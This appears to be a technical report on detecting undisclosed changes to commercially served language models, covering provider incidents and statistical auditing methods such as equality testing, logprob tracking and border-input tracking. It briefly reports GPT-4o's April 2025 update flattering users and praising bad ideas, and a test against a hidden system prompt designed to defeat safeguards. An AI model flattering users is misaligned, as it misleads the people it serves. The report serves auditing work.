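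Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month, because the early reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The original fault was also small. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted and all of them fail, a score out of 100 falls by at most 0.8 points, which is hard to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's privacy controls also restricted engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

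The company admitted to more problems over about three weeks. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* records that Anthropic first acknowledged 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a later notice that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been affected for about a month. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). The 16% figure appeared only in the postmortem on 17 September. "A small percentage" may well be accurate as a monthly average, but it gave customers little idea of what had happened on 31 August.

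Anthropic also wrote in the postmortem, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Its published evidence supports the claim that these three faults were accidents. Outsiders have to take the general denial on trust because they cannot see the decisions it covers.

### New weights and borrowed names

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. Users posted examples in which it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI tried to correct this with a new system prompt and began to roll the update back on 28 April. The company later admitted its offline evaluations and its tests on small groups of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

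OpenAI could roll the update back because it still had the earlier version. It told users that they were back on an earlier GPT-4o with more balanced behaviour, which was also a kind of continuity claim. Users could see that the model flattered them less, but they could not check which snapshot they were getting.

OpenAI announced a later update before any complaints. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), dated 6 August, introduced a version of Sol tuned for everyday conversation and meant to give more focused and factually accurate answers. OpenAI mentions training it to behave differently with users thought to be under 18, which suggests new weights as well as new instructions. The version of Sol used for Codex and for ChatGPT's Work mode did not change. From that day, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two different models, depending on which OpenAI product or mode a person was using.

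The announcement claims that answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant on a set of financial, medical and legal questions. This comparison with an older model doesn't show how the new Sol compares with the Sol people had been using the day before, which they would need to know to decide whether their own prompts were still safe to rely on.

A provider can also change which model a name points to without altering either model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which rents out access to open models, redirected the name Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model. The name includes a version number, so it looks pinned. Customers had an unusual advantage here because the original Mistral model's weights are public, so anyone with a suitable machine could run it and compare its answers with those from the redirected name.

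### The return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Infobae's *Sam Altman se disculpó por el lanzamiento “caótico” de GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report on a later launch, mentions that users were upset. Many had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

OpenAI presented the restored GPT-4o as the model people had missed. Keeping the name implied that the model was unchanged, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of its answers from before its removal and after its return. Some users insisted that the restored model was different.

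GPT-4o's restoration was a much easier case than Fable 5's. OpenAI had not withdrawn GPT-4o over a fault in its safeguards, so it had no obvious reason to alter the model before bringing it back. Developers could also still use GPT-4o through the API in the meantime, so a user could have compared the restored version with the API version. The comparison would have been imperfect, because ChatGPT adds its own system prompt and may have used a different snapshot. Fable 5 was suspended in both the apps and the API, so only answers saved before the suspension could serve as a reference.

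### Why complaints are weak evidence

In the Claude cases above, users noticed something real before the provider confirmed it. This doesn't mean that users are usually right, because unfounded complaints rarely lead to a postmortem. Willison thought the Opus 4.1 incident was worth noting because such complaints often prove unfounded.

Codex users had been reporting declining performance since around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025, and OpenAI assigned a group of engineers to investigate full-time for a week. They tested successive versions of the Codex program, each type of hardware, and two months of changes to the prompts. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that they found no single large problem that would explain a steady decline.

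OpenAI's investigation of Codex did find several small faults. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. When a conversation gets too long, Codex has the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Accuracy fell each time this happened, and more sessions were now long enough to trigger it. Users had also connected more external tools to Codex, and simpler setups did better in OpenAI's evaluations. Part of the decline users experienced was therefore real but came from how they were using the program. OpenAI was investigating its own product, so its findings deserve some caution, though admitting small faults makes them more credible than a flat denial would have been.

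People tend to give a model harder work as they come to trust it. Suppose it solves 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. A user who starts with four easy tasks for every hard one will see it solve 82% of them. If the mix later becomes half and half, the rate falls to 70%, and the user may well think the model has been downgraded.

Novelty can have a similar effect. At first, the new model impresses users by doing things the previous one could not. After a month they expect this and notice the failures more. People are also more likely to adopt a model if their first few attempts happened to go well, in which case their later results will probably be more ordinary.

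Even when a model hasn't changed, chance alone will give many users bad weeks. If a model solves 80% of a user's tasks, and the user gives it 20 independent tasks a week, the probability that it solves 12 or fewer in a particular week is about 3%. Over ten weeks, the probability of at least one such week is about 28%. Among 100,000 such users, roughly 3,200 would get results this bad in any given week. Those who post about it online will find others with the same experience, while people who had an unusually good week have little reason to post.

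GPT-6 Astra is a current example of a model that drew complaints about something other than a decline. OpenAI began to release it on 3 September 2026, and complaints followed almost at once. Many were about access. Infobae reported that subscribers to the expensive Pro plan were angry that they could not use it yet. In *Astra for Coding*, written four days after the launch, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) called Astra an incredibly impressive model. His main complaint was that AI engineering demands ever more effort for no better output.

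Some users said in September that Astra had got worse. These impressions are not yet evidence that OpenAI changed it. The release was staggered, so people started on different days, and few had used the model long enough to have a baseline. Users who disagree about its quality may be using different effort levels. The July experiment on Sol is a reason to take the possibility of a change seriously, but it can't substitute for evidence about Astra. Gathering that evidence could start with comparing dated answers to the same prompts, at the same effort and through the same product.

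Specific complaints are much more useful to engineers than general ones, even when a thousand people agree that a model "feels dumber". Thai characters in the middle of an English answer, for example, are hard to attribute to users' disappointed expectations. Anthropic says that users who described particular changes and posted reproducible examples helped it isolate its faults. OpenAI upgraded its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a bad Codex conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it.

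### Why providers change models quickly

Chauvin and colleagues list safety updates, lower costs and infrastructure changes as the usual reasons for changing a served model. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* describes major optimisations to the models, the software that runs them, and the program that Codex and ChatGPT Work use to manage tasks. The company says it has a billion active users, so even a small saving per request justifies a lot of engineering work. Users also benefit if the saving leads to faster answers or higher limits.

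Providers also serve one model on several kinds of hardware. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and each needs its own optimised software. Engineers have to update these versions separately while trying to keep their answers equivalent. The Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on or off, and was working on removing 80 more. With that many flags, even the provider can find it hard to determine which configuration a particular user had at a given time.

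Experiments also give providers a reason not to announce changes. A company that wants to know whether users can do without some of a model's reasoning will learn less if it tells them in advance, because they will start to look for mistakes. This is a sensible way to run a study, but users in the experimental group get a different product from the one they think they are using.

Making changes quickly also lets a provider undo damage. OpenAI could not reasonably have given two weeks' notice before withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o, nor could xAI before removing the instructions that triggered Grok's bad behavior. A rule could therefore require notice of ordinary changes and exempt urgent repairs. But Anthropic's engineers meant the rewrite of the sampling software as a repair, and they shipped the clearing of old reasoning and the word limit as improvements. An exemption for changes that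 the provider believes are harmless would have covered all three.

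## Detecting a change from the model's outputs

A tester can record an endpoint's answers before a pause, send the same prompts afterwards, and check whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain. This needs no cooperation from the provider, and it relies on a written record instead of users' memories of how good the model was. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) set out the form of the check that later work has mostly followed.

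The tester first picks a set of prompts. Let π(x) be the share of requests that use prompt *x*. Let P(y | x) be the probability of answer *y* to that prompt before the pause, and Q(y | x) the probability afterwards. The hypothesis of no change is

$$H_0:\quad \pi(x)\,P(y\mid x)=\pi(x)\,Q(y\mid x)\quad\text{for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

Prompts outside the chosen set have π(x) = 0, so the hypothesis doesn't cover them. A tester can therefore leave out requests about hacking when testing the rest of Fable 5. Anthropic openly changed how the service handles those requests, so P and Q surely differ on some of them.

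The tester then computes a number, the test statistic, that grows as the two samples become more different. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least that large if nothing changed. If the tester declares a change whenever the p-value is below 5%, about one in twenty comparisons of an unchanged endpoint with itself will produce a false alarm. The power of a test is the share of real changes that it detects.

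A permutation test gives the p-value without any theory of how language models behave. The tester pools all the answers, randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic, repeating this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, so the real statistic should look like the shuffled ones. If only 1 shuffle in 1,000 produces a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.001.

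Choosing the statistic is the hard part. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so about 10<sup>255</sup> different 50-token answers are possible. Two samples of ten answers from the same model may well have none in common, in which case counting exact matches can't show whether the model has changed.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao and colleagues use a kernel, a rule that scores how alike two answers are. Their best results came from the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

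$$k(y,y')=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}\{y_i=y'_i\}$$

Here *L* is the maximum length of an answer. If words were tokens, "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" would score 2. The test has five steps:

1. The tester chooses the prompts. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 short passages from Wikipedia.
2. The tester collects an average of ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, cut off at 50 tokens, and does the same again after the pause.
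3. For answers to the same prompt, the tester works out the average similarity within the first set, within the second set, and between the two sets.
4. The two averages within sets, minus twice the average between sets, give a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
5. The tester shuffles the answers to get a p-value.

If *D<sub>P</sub>* and *D<sub>Q</sub>* are the two sets of *N* prompt-and-answer pairs, and *k* is zero whenever the prompts differ, the estimate is

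$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\left[\sum_{z\neq z'\in D_P}k(z,z')+\sum_{z\neq z'\in D_Q}k(z,z')\right]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{z\in D_P}\sum_{z'\in D_Q}k(z,z')$$

For example, suppose a model outputs "yes" to a prompt 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time before the pause, and each half the time afterwards. Two old answers match with probability 0.58, two new ones with probability 0.5, and an old and a new one with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. If nothing had changed, it would be 0.58 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.

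The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss changes in how tokens are combined. Suppose a model used to answer "red car" or "blue van" equally often and now answers "red van" or "blue car" equally often. Each word is as common in its position as before, so the distance is zero, even though the old and new models never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation because the changes that providers make in practice tend to shift the frequencies of individual tokens too.

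The test had a median power of 77.4% on open models that had been quantized, or watermarked by biasing the choice of words so that software can recognise the text later. Its power varied widely between models. It detected rounding the weights to 8 bits every time for Llama 3 70B, but only 8% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, hardly more than the false-alarm rate. It was also weak at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In these cases the change may have barely affected the answers, and a user might not mind missing it.

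The results on fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, matter more for a suspended model. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code in one pass of 42 small steps. The test then detected the change more than half the time using the Wikipedia passages. So if a provider retrains a model to refuse requests for exploits, a tester may be able to detect the change with prompts unrelated to security.

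In the summer of 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, while all of Together AI's passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.

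### Comparing token probabilities

If an endpoint returns logprobs, the tester can do much better with much less text. Chauvin and colleagues call their method logprob tracking. The tester sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logprobs of the most probable first tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. The tester repeats this *N* times before and *N* times after the pause, and averages the logprob of each token over each set. The statistic is the average gap between the old and new averages:

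$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{\text{ before}}-\bar a_i^{\text{ after}}\right|$$

where *n* is the number of different tokens that appeared in any of the lists. Sometimes a token is in one list and missing from another. It must then have been less probable than everything on the second list, so the tester gives it the lowest logprob there. A permutation test supplies the p-value, as before.

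To see why this is so much more sensitive than reading the text, suppose there are two possible tokens, and an update moves their probabilities from 73% and 27% to 70% and 30%. The logprobs go from −0.31 and −1.31 to −0.36 and −1.20, and *S* is about 0.08. If batching and the other causes of jitter move each logprob by only a few hundredths, ten requests on each side are plenty. A tester who sees only the tokens has to estimate the two percentages by counting. To tell a probability *p* from a probability *q* with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of answers needed on each side is roughly

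$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,\bigl[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\bigr]}{(p-q)^2}$$

which comes to about 3,500 here.

One token in reply to a one-letter prompt can reveal an update to, say, the model's knowledge of chemistry, because fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights and so shift the probabilities a little nearly everywhere. Chauvin and colleagues compared prompts of different lengths, and the longest improved detection by only about one percentage point. The method can miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that makes the model end its answers sooner.

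### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Many endpoints return no logprobs but let the customer lower the temperature. For these, Chauvin and colleagues developed a second method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely next token.

Suppose that only two tokens matter and that the first leads the second by *d* in logits. At temperature *T* the software picks the first with probability

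$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Now let an update raise the lead by 0.01, a tiny amount. The table gives the probability of the first token before and after.

| Temperature | Tied prompt (*d* = 0) | Ordinary prompt (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

Lowering the temperature hides the change on the ordinary prompt, because the model then outputs the same top token every time, both before and after the change. It has the opposite effect on the prompt where the top tokens are tied, making an otherwise undetectable change obvious.

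Chauvin and colleagues express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which determines how well the best possible test can do. With two tokens, and an update that changes the lead by a small amount δ, their formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{\delta^2}{T^2}\,p\,(1-p)$$

If two tokens tie, *p*(1 − *p*) is ¼ at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. If one token leads, 1 − *p* shrinks exponentially as *T* falls, which outweighs the growth of 1/*T*², and the ratio goes to zero. The researchers prove that both results hold for any number of tokens and almost any small change to the weights.

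Rounding makes some logits exactly equal, which would almost never happen with perfectly precise arithmetic, and the jitter between requests then lets either token come out ahead. To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. On most endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests.

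The tester then samples each border input, say 50 times, to learn which tokens occur. After the pause, the tester samples it again. The simplest rule is to declare a change if any token appears in one set and not in the other. If *k* tokens are exactly tied and nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm with *n*<sub>1</sub> old and *n*<sub>2</sub> new samples is at most

$$k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

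With two tied tokens, 50 old samples and 3 new ones, the first term is practically zero and the second is 2 × (½)³, or 25%, which is the chance that three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way. Using more prompts under this rule makes a false alarm more likely. With five prompts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 76%.

Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a different rule in their live monitoring, which had these sample sizes. They measured how far the new frequencies on each prompt were from the old ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged over the prompts. They counted a change only if this average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. If the old frequencies were evenly split between two answers, three new samples are at a distance of 1/6 when they split two to one and 0.5 when they are identical. With five such prompts, the average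 can reach 0.5 only if every prompt produces three identical answers, which happens by chance about once in 1,000 checks and would almost never happen four days running.

Three new samples are reasonable for a tester who checks dozens of endpoints every day. A tester investigating a single pause can take more, and ten bring the bound for one prompt down to 0.2%. But real ties are rarely exact. A token with a probability of 5% will be missing from 50 samples about 8% of the time, so with large samples it is better to compare frequencies than to look for missing tokens.

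### How small a change the methods can detect

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes an open model and produces copies with large to very small alterations, made by fine-tuning on real chat conversations, deleting a fraction of the weights, or adding random noise. Each method's score is its AUC, the probability that its statistic is higher for an altered copy than for the original. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

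The two papers used TinyChange differently, so the two halves of this table are not directly comparable.

| Set-up | Method | AUC | Cost of hourly monitoring per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob paper: 5 models, 290 altered copies | Logprob tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| | Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| B3IT paper: 9 models, a wider range of changes | B3IT | about 0.9 | $2.2 |
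| | Model equality testing at temperature zero | 0.88 | $67 |

The costs in the two papers assume prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, but they cover different request rates. The logprob paper's token counts yield $0.14 only if the monitor sends one request an hour, so collecting ten samples takes ten hours. B3IT's $2.2 covers 15 requests an hour. This difference matters little for a single check after a pause, because one complete equality test costs about 33 cents at these prices and one logprob test costs a thirtieth of a cent.

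In the first half of the table, the 95% confidence intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), so the overall scores don't establish which is better. Logprob tracking has a clearer advantage on the smallest changes. It reliably detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, the smallest share tested, while the algebra questions required the deletion of about one in sixteen and equality testing required half. Logprob tracking also detected a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, and B3IT had an AUC of 0.87 on a change of that size.

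All the methods in the first paper had difficulty detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning. One LoRA step moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step. This matters for Fable 5 because Anthropic named parameter-efficient fine-tuning as one way its hidden launch safeguard might work. A company would normally train for far more than a few steps, which should make the change easier to detect, but TinyChange doesn't show how much easier.

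The largest model in either paper has about nine billion weights. Frontier models are much bigger and run on far more complicated systems, so the exact scores may not apply to them.

### What live monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues used logprob tracking on 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers, sending each endpoint a request every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

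| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

OpenAI's endpoints had no suspected changes, whereas at the average rate for all ten providers they would have had about six. One of Azure's two suspected changes was on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts on its own cloud, so the same model may be less stable on one host than on another. The table has no endpoints from Anthropic or Google.

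The researchers flagged a change only when the statistic *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of roughly 2.7, whereas the update in the two-token example above had an *S* of 0.08. The researchers needed a high threshold because they didn't know when real changes had happened, and a lower one would have produced too many false alarms. The absence of flagged changes for OpenAI therefore rules out large, lasting shifts in the first token, but many smaller updates could have gone undetected.

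The researchers also asked some providers about changes they had suspected early on. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 were to open-weight models, whose published weights might lead customers to expect stability.

With B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days in early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on Anthropic's own API. They found eight lasting changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year, against 0.86 in the earlier study. The higher rate doesn't show that changes have become more common, because the researchers chose cheap endpoints for the second study and used a different threshold. One of the eight changes, the redirected Mistral name, appears in Together AI's changelog. Two more, on DeepSeek models at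 Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, came around the time Together announced a similar swap for the same model, and the researchers suspect that other providers did the same.

Providers rarely confirm that a detected change was real. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, report one case from Stability Monitor, a service run by Project VAIL, where most of them work. Every few hours the service sends an endpoint 800 short requests and compares the answers with a baseline. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had moved the model to another hardware supplier. The alarm was correct, since P did differ from Q, but Parasail's explanation did not involve new weights. Rejecting P = Q does not distinguish a change like this from retraining.

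Leshin and colleagues also tested their service on changes they made themselves. It detected a different model, a new version, quantization and new inference software at the first check after each change. It needed 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. No single check was conclusive, but the service accumulates evidence across checks, so a small, steady difference eventually passes the threshold. After a pause, a tester can likewise keep sampling for several weeks if the first comparison is ambiguous.

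### What current endpoints allow

The most sensitive methods need token log probabilities (logprobs), which providers of leading models increasingly withhold. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and 164 of them returned logprobs. Those 164 included all of xAI's models on OpenRouter and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. GPT-6 Astra returns no logprobs, so logprob tracking can't be used on it.

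B3IT also fails on Astra and, at least on Amazon's cloud, on Fable 5, because customers cannot lower the temperature. At temperature 1, the tied prompt in the table above goes from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need over 600,000 answers on each side to detect that change.

Logprob tracking and B3IT are cheap because they use only the first token the model produces, but a reasoning model's first token belongs to its reasoning. If the provider shows the reasoning, the tester can use its first token. Chauvin and colleagues had to stop testing two OpenAI models on Amazon's cloud because the service hid the reasoning. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in the successor to Fable 5, so a tester could not avoid the problem that way.

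This leaves methods that use only the final text at ordinary settings. Equality testing qualifies, since Gao and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. A newer method, from Miao, Huang and colleagues' *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), suits the purpose even better. They designed it to catch resellers that swap an expensive model for a cheaper one. The tester asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models have odd and fairly stable preferences in such choices, so the frequencies of the answers identify the model. The tester compares the frequencies for each question and combines the resulting p-values, giving most weight to the smallest, so a clear difference on one question is enough to detect a change.

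An audit uses five questions and 250 requests, and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 on the four models the researchers priced. They tested 16 models, including the recent Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, and detected most swaps of one model for another. The tester can store the reference fingerprint and reuse it later, which is necessary for comparing a model before and after a pause.

Detecting a slightly updated version of the same model is harder than detecting a different model. If the model picks an option about half the time, a tester with 50 answers to the question from each version can reliably detect a shift in that option's popularity only if it is at least about 27 percentage points. With 1,000 answers from each version, the smallest shift the tester can reliably detect falls to about 6 points. At these prices a tester can easily afford the larger sample. Miao and colleagues also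 found that changes to settings could trigger an alarm even though the model was the same, and that some models were much more prone to this than others.

### The sample has to exist before the pause

All these methods compare new answers with old ones. If a model's weights are published, the tester can run them to produce the old answers at any time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), for example, assumes that the tester has a certified copy of the model. Fable 5's weights are not published, so the tester can only use answers saved before the suspension. Comparing the restored Fable 5 with Mythos 5 would not help, because Anthropic could have updated both.

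Border inputs don't get around this, because they are largely specific to one model. If a prompt produces a tie on one model, its odds of producing one on a different model are only about 1.07 times what they would otherwise be. A tester who looks for border inputs after the pause will find those of the current model and learn nothing about the old one.

Anyone who wanted a reference sample of Fable 5 had to collect it in the three days after launch, before the evening of 12 June, without knowing that the model was about to become unavailable. The tester would have had to avoid questions about hacking, biology and building AI models, the last because the safeguard on that topic was changing during those days. Someone who routinely sampled every new model at launch could have done this without difficulty.

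A developer who only kept logs from before the pause has weaker evidence, usually one old answer to each of many prompts. The developer can use these answers by adapting the rank-based test, which checks where one answer from the endpoint ranks among several from the reference model. In the reverse version, the developer sends each old prompt to the endpoint 19 times and ranks the old answer by length among the 20 answers. If the model is unchanged, every rank is equally likely, so with 400 prompts about 20 old answers should fall at each rank. If the old answers are mostly among the shortest, the model now writes longer answers. This detects only changes in length, although the developer could rank the answers by any other property that a program can measure. The original test ranks answers using the reference model's token probabilities, which is more sensitive but impossible here.

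How the tester collects the sample affects what it can prove later. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of whether audits of model fairness go out of date, compares answers from GPT-4.1 collected about a year apart. The older answers came without the model name that an API normally returns, and no billing record for them survived. The claim that GPT-4.1 wrote them therefore rests on the code that collected them. A tester can avoid this by saving:

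- the complete request, with every setting and any system prompt;
- the complete response, including the model name and any sign of a refusal or fallback;
- the time, the endpoint and the billing record.

The sample should also cover several days and different times of day, so that the tester can compare answers from different days before the pause and measure how much the endpoint varies while supposedly unchanged. Leshin and colleagues monitored Kimi K2, an open model, at several companies in November 2025. The endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was stable throughout, while DeepInfra's set off an alarm at nearly every check. If DeepInfra had taken a model offline and restored it that month, the model's answers would almost certainly have failed a test of P = Q, but they would have failed without the pause too.

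## Why a passed output test does not prove sameness

An output test can also pass a model that has changed. How much a passed test shows depends on which differences it could have detected.

### Tests with too little power

Suppose that, before any test, there is a 20% chance that a provider changed a model's weights during a pause. Call this chance *c*, the test's power *w* and its false-alarm rate α. If the endpoint passes, the chance that the weights changed is

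$$P(\text{changed}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{c\,(1-w)}{c\,(1-w)+(1-c)(1-\alpha)}$$

If there is a 20% chance before the test that the model has changed, passing a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power (the probability of detecting a real change) lowers that chance to 1.3%. With 8% power, a pass lowers it only to 19.5%. Gao and colleagues measured 8% power for Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to 8 bits, so a pass would have been almost no evidence against that change.

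Other tests miss quantization too. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish the answers of four open models from those of versions with 8-bit weights, using 10,000 answers from each version. The classifiers were right 49% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. Benchmark scores also barely changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 77.8 after quantization.

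A tester can measure how sensitive an output test is by deliberately making a change and checking how often the test detects it. Nobody outside Anthropic can retrain Fable 5, but a tester can lower its reasoning effort or add a sentence to the system prompt. A tester can also fine-tune an open model as a rough stand-in for retraining. "This test would have detected a change of this size 95% of the time" is a much stronger result than "we found no difference", provided that the tester fixed the size in advance, as with an equivalence margin.

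### Behaviour too rare to appear

A change may affect only a few answers in a thousand. If a restored model produces some harmful output with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent answers contain none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

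After 300 clean outputs, the rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1%. On a service with a million requests a day, that would mean 10,000 harmful answers a day. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes three million clean outputs. These would cost less than $600 at the prices Miao and colleagues give for very short answers. Long answers cost far more, and a person or program has to check each one.

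The bound applies only to the mix of prompts in the sample, so testers are much more likely to detect a behaviour if they choose prompts that provoke it. Suppose the behaviour appears in one in 100,000 ordinary conversations but in one in 50 conversations about a particular subject. A test of 300 prompts on that subject would miss it only about 0.2% of the time. However, this helps only with behaviour the testers have thought of.

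### When only some requests reach another model

A provider may serve the old model to most users and a different model to the rest, deliberately or through a routing fault. If 1% of requests go to the different model, a test of 100 requests has a 37% chance of never reaching it (0.99<sup>100</sup>). Even a request that reaches it may return an answer the old model could also have given.

That calculation assumes random routing. In Anthropic's 2025 fault the routing was sticky, so a tester with one account could have sent many requests without reaching a misconfigured server. Testers can reduce this risk by spreading requests over several accounts, regions and times of day.

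Tests that compare averages can also miss partial changes, because the unchanged answers dilute the changed ones. If a share *q* of answers comes from another model, the distance in the equality test is multiplied by *q*². In the earlier yes-or-no example, the distance was 0.08 when the probabilities changed for every request, but it is only 0.0008 when they change for 10% of requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from 8-bit versions of the same models. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test detected the mixture only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

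*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* offers a method meant to cope better with such mixtures. The tester sends 100 real questions that people have asked ChatGPT, gets one answer to each from the endpoint, and generates 100 answers to each on a trusted copy of the model. To score an answer, the software finds each token's place in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, takes the logarithm of that place, and averages over the answer. The tester ranks each of the endpoint's *n* answers among the 100 others, converts the ranks to values between 0 and 1, sorts them from *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>*n*</sub>, and measures how far they are from the even spread expected if the model is the same:

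$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(u_k-\frac{k-\tfrac12}{n}\right)^2+\frac{1}{12n}$$

The researchers varied the share of answers from an altered model between 0 and 100% and averaged the test's power over all shares. A test that raised alarms at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. Their test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 for a hidden system prompt designed to defeat the model's safeguards, and between 0.39 and 0.64 for weights rounded to 4 bits. For weights rounded to 8 bits, it scored 0.13 on a Llama model and 0.05 on Gemma and Mistral models, so passing the test is no evidence that the Gemma or Mistral weights haven't been rounded to 8 bits.

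### Allowing for honest differences

A test that compares an endpoint with a single reference copy can also raise alarms over trivial differences. When the same researchers ran the equality test on a Mistral model at the hosting company Hugging Face, it raised an alarm every time because the service dropped a space at the start of each answer. With the space restored, it raised an alarm 21% of the time. Honest providers also differ in more important ways, such as default temperature, penalties for repeated words and standing instructions.

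Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test an endpoint against 16 to 19 settings that they count as legitimate. By their definition, a provider is honest if it serves the claimed model under any one of these settings. Their method exploits a difference in pattern. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few answers that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to write. The test has four steps:

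1. The tester scores how surprising each answer is under the claimed model at temperature *T*. If *s<sub>t</sub>* is minus the logarithm of the probability of the token at position *t*, and *H<sub>t</sub>* and *σ<sub>t</sub>*² are the mean and variance of that quantity under the model, the score is

$$z(T)=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

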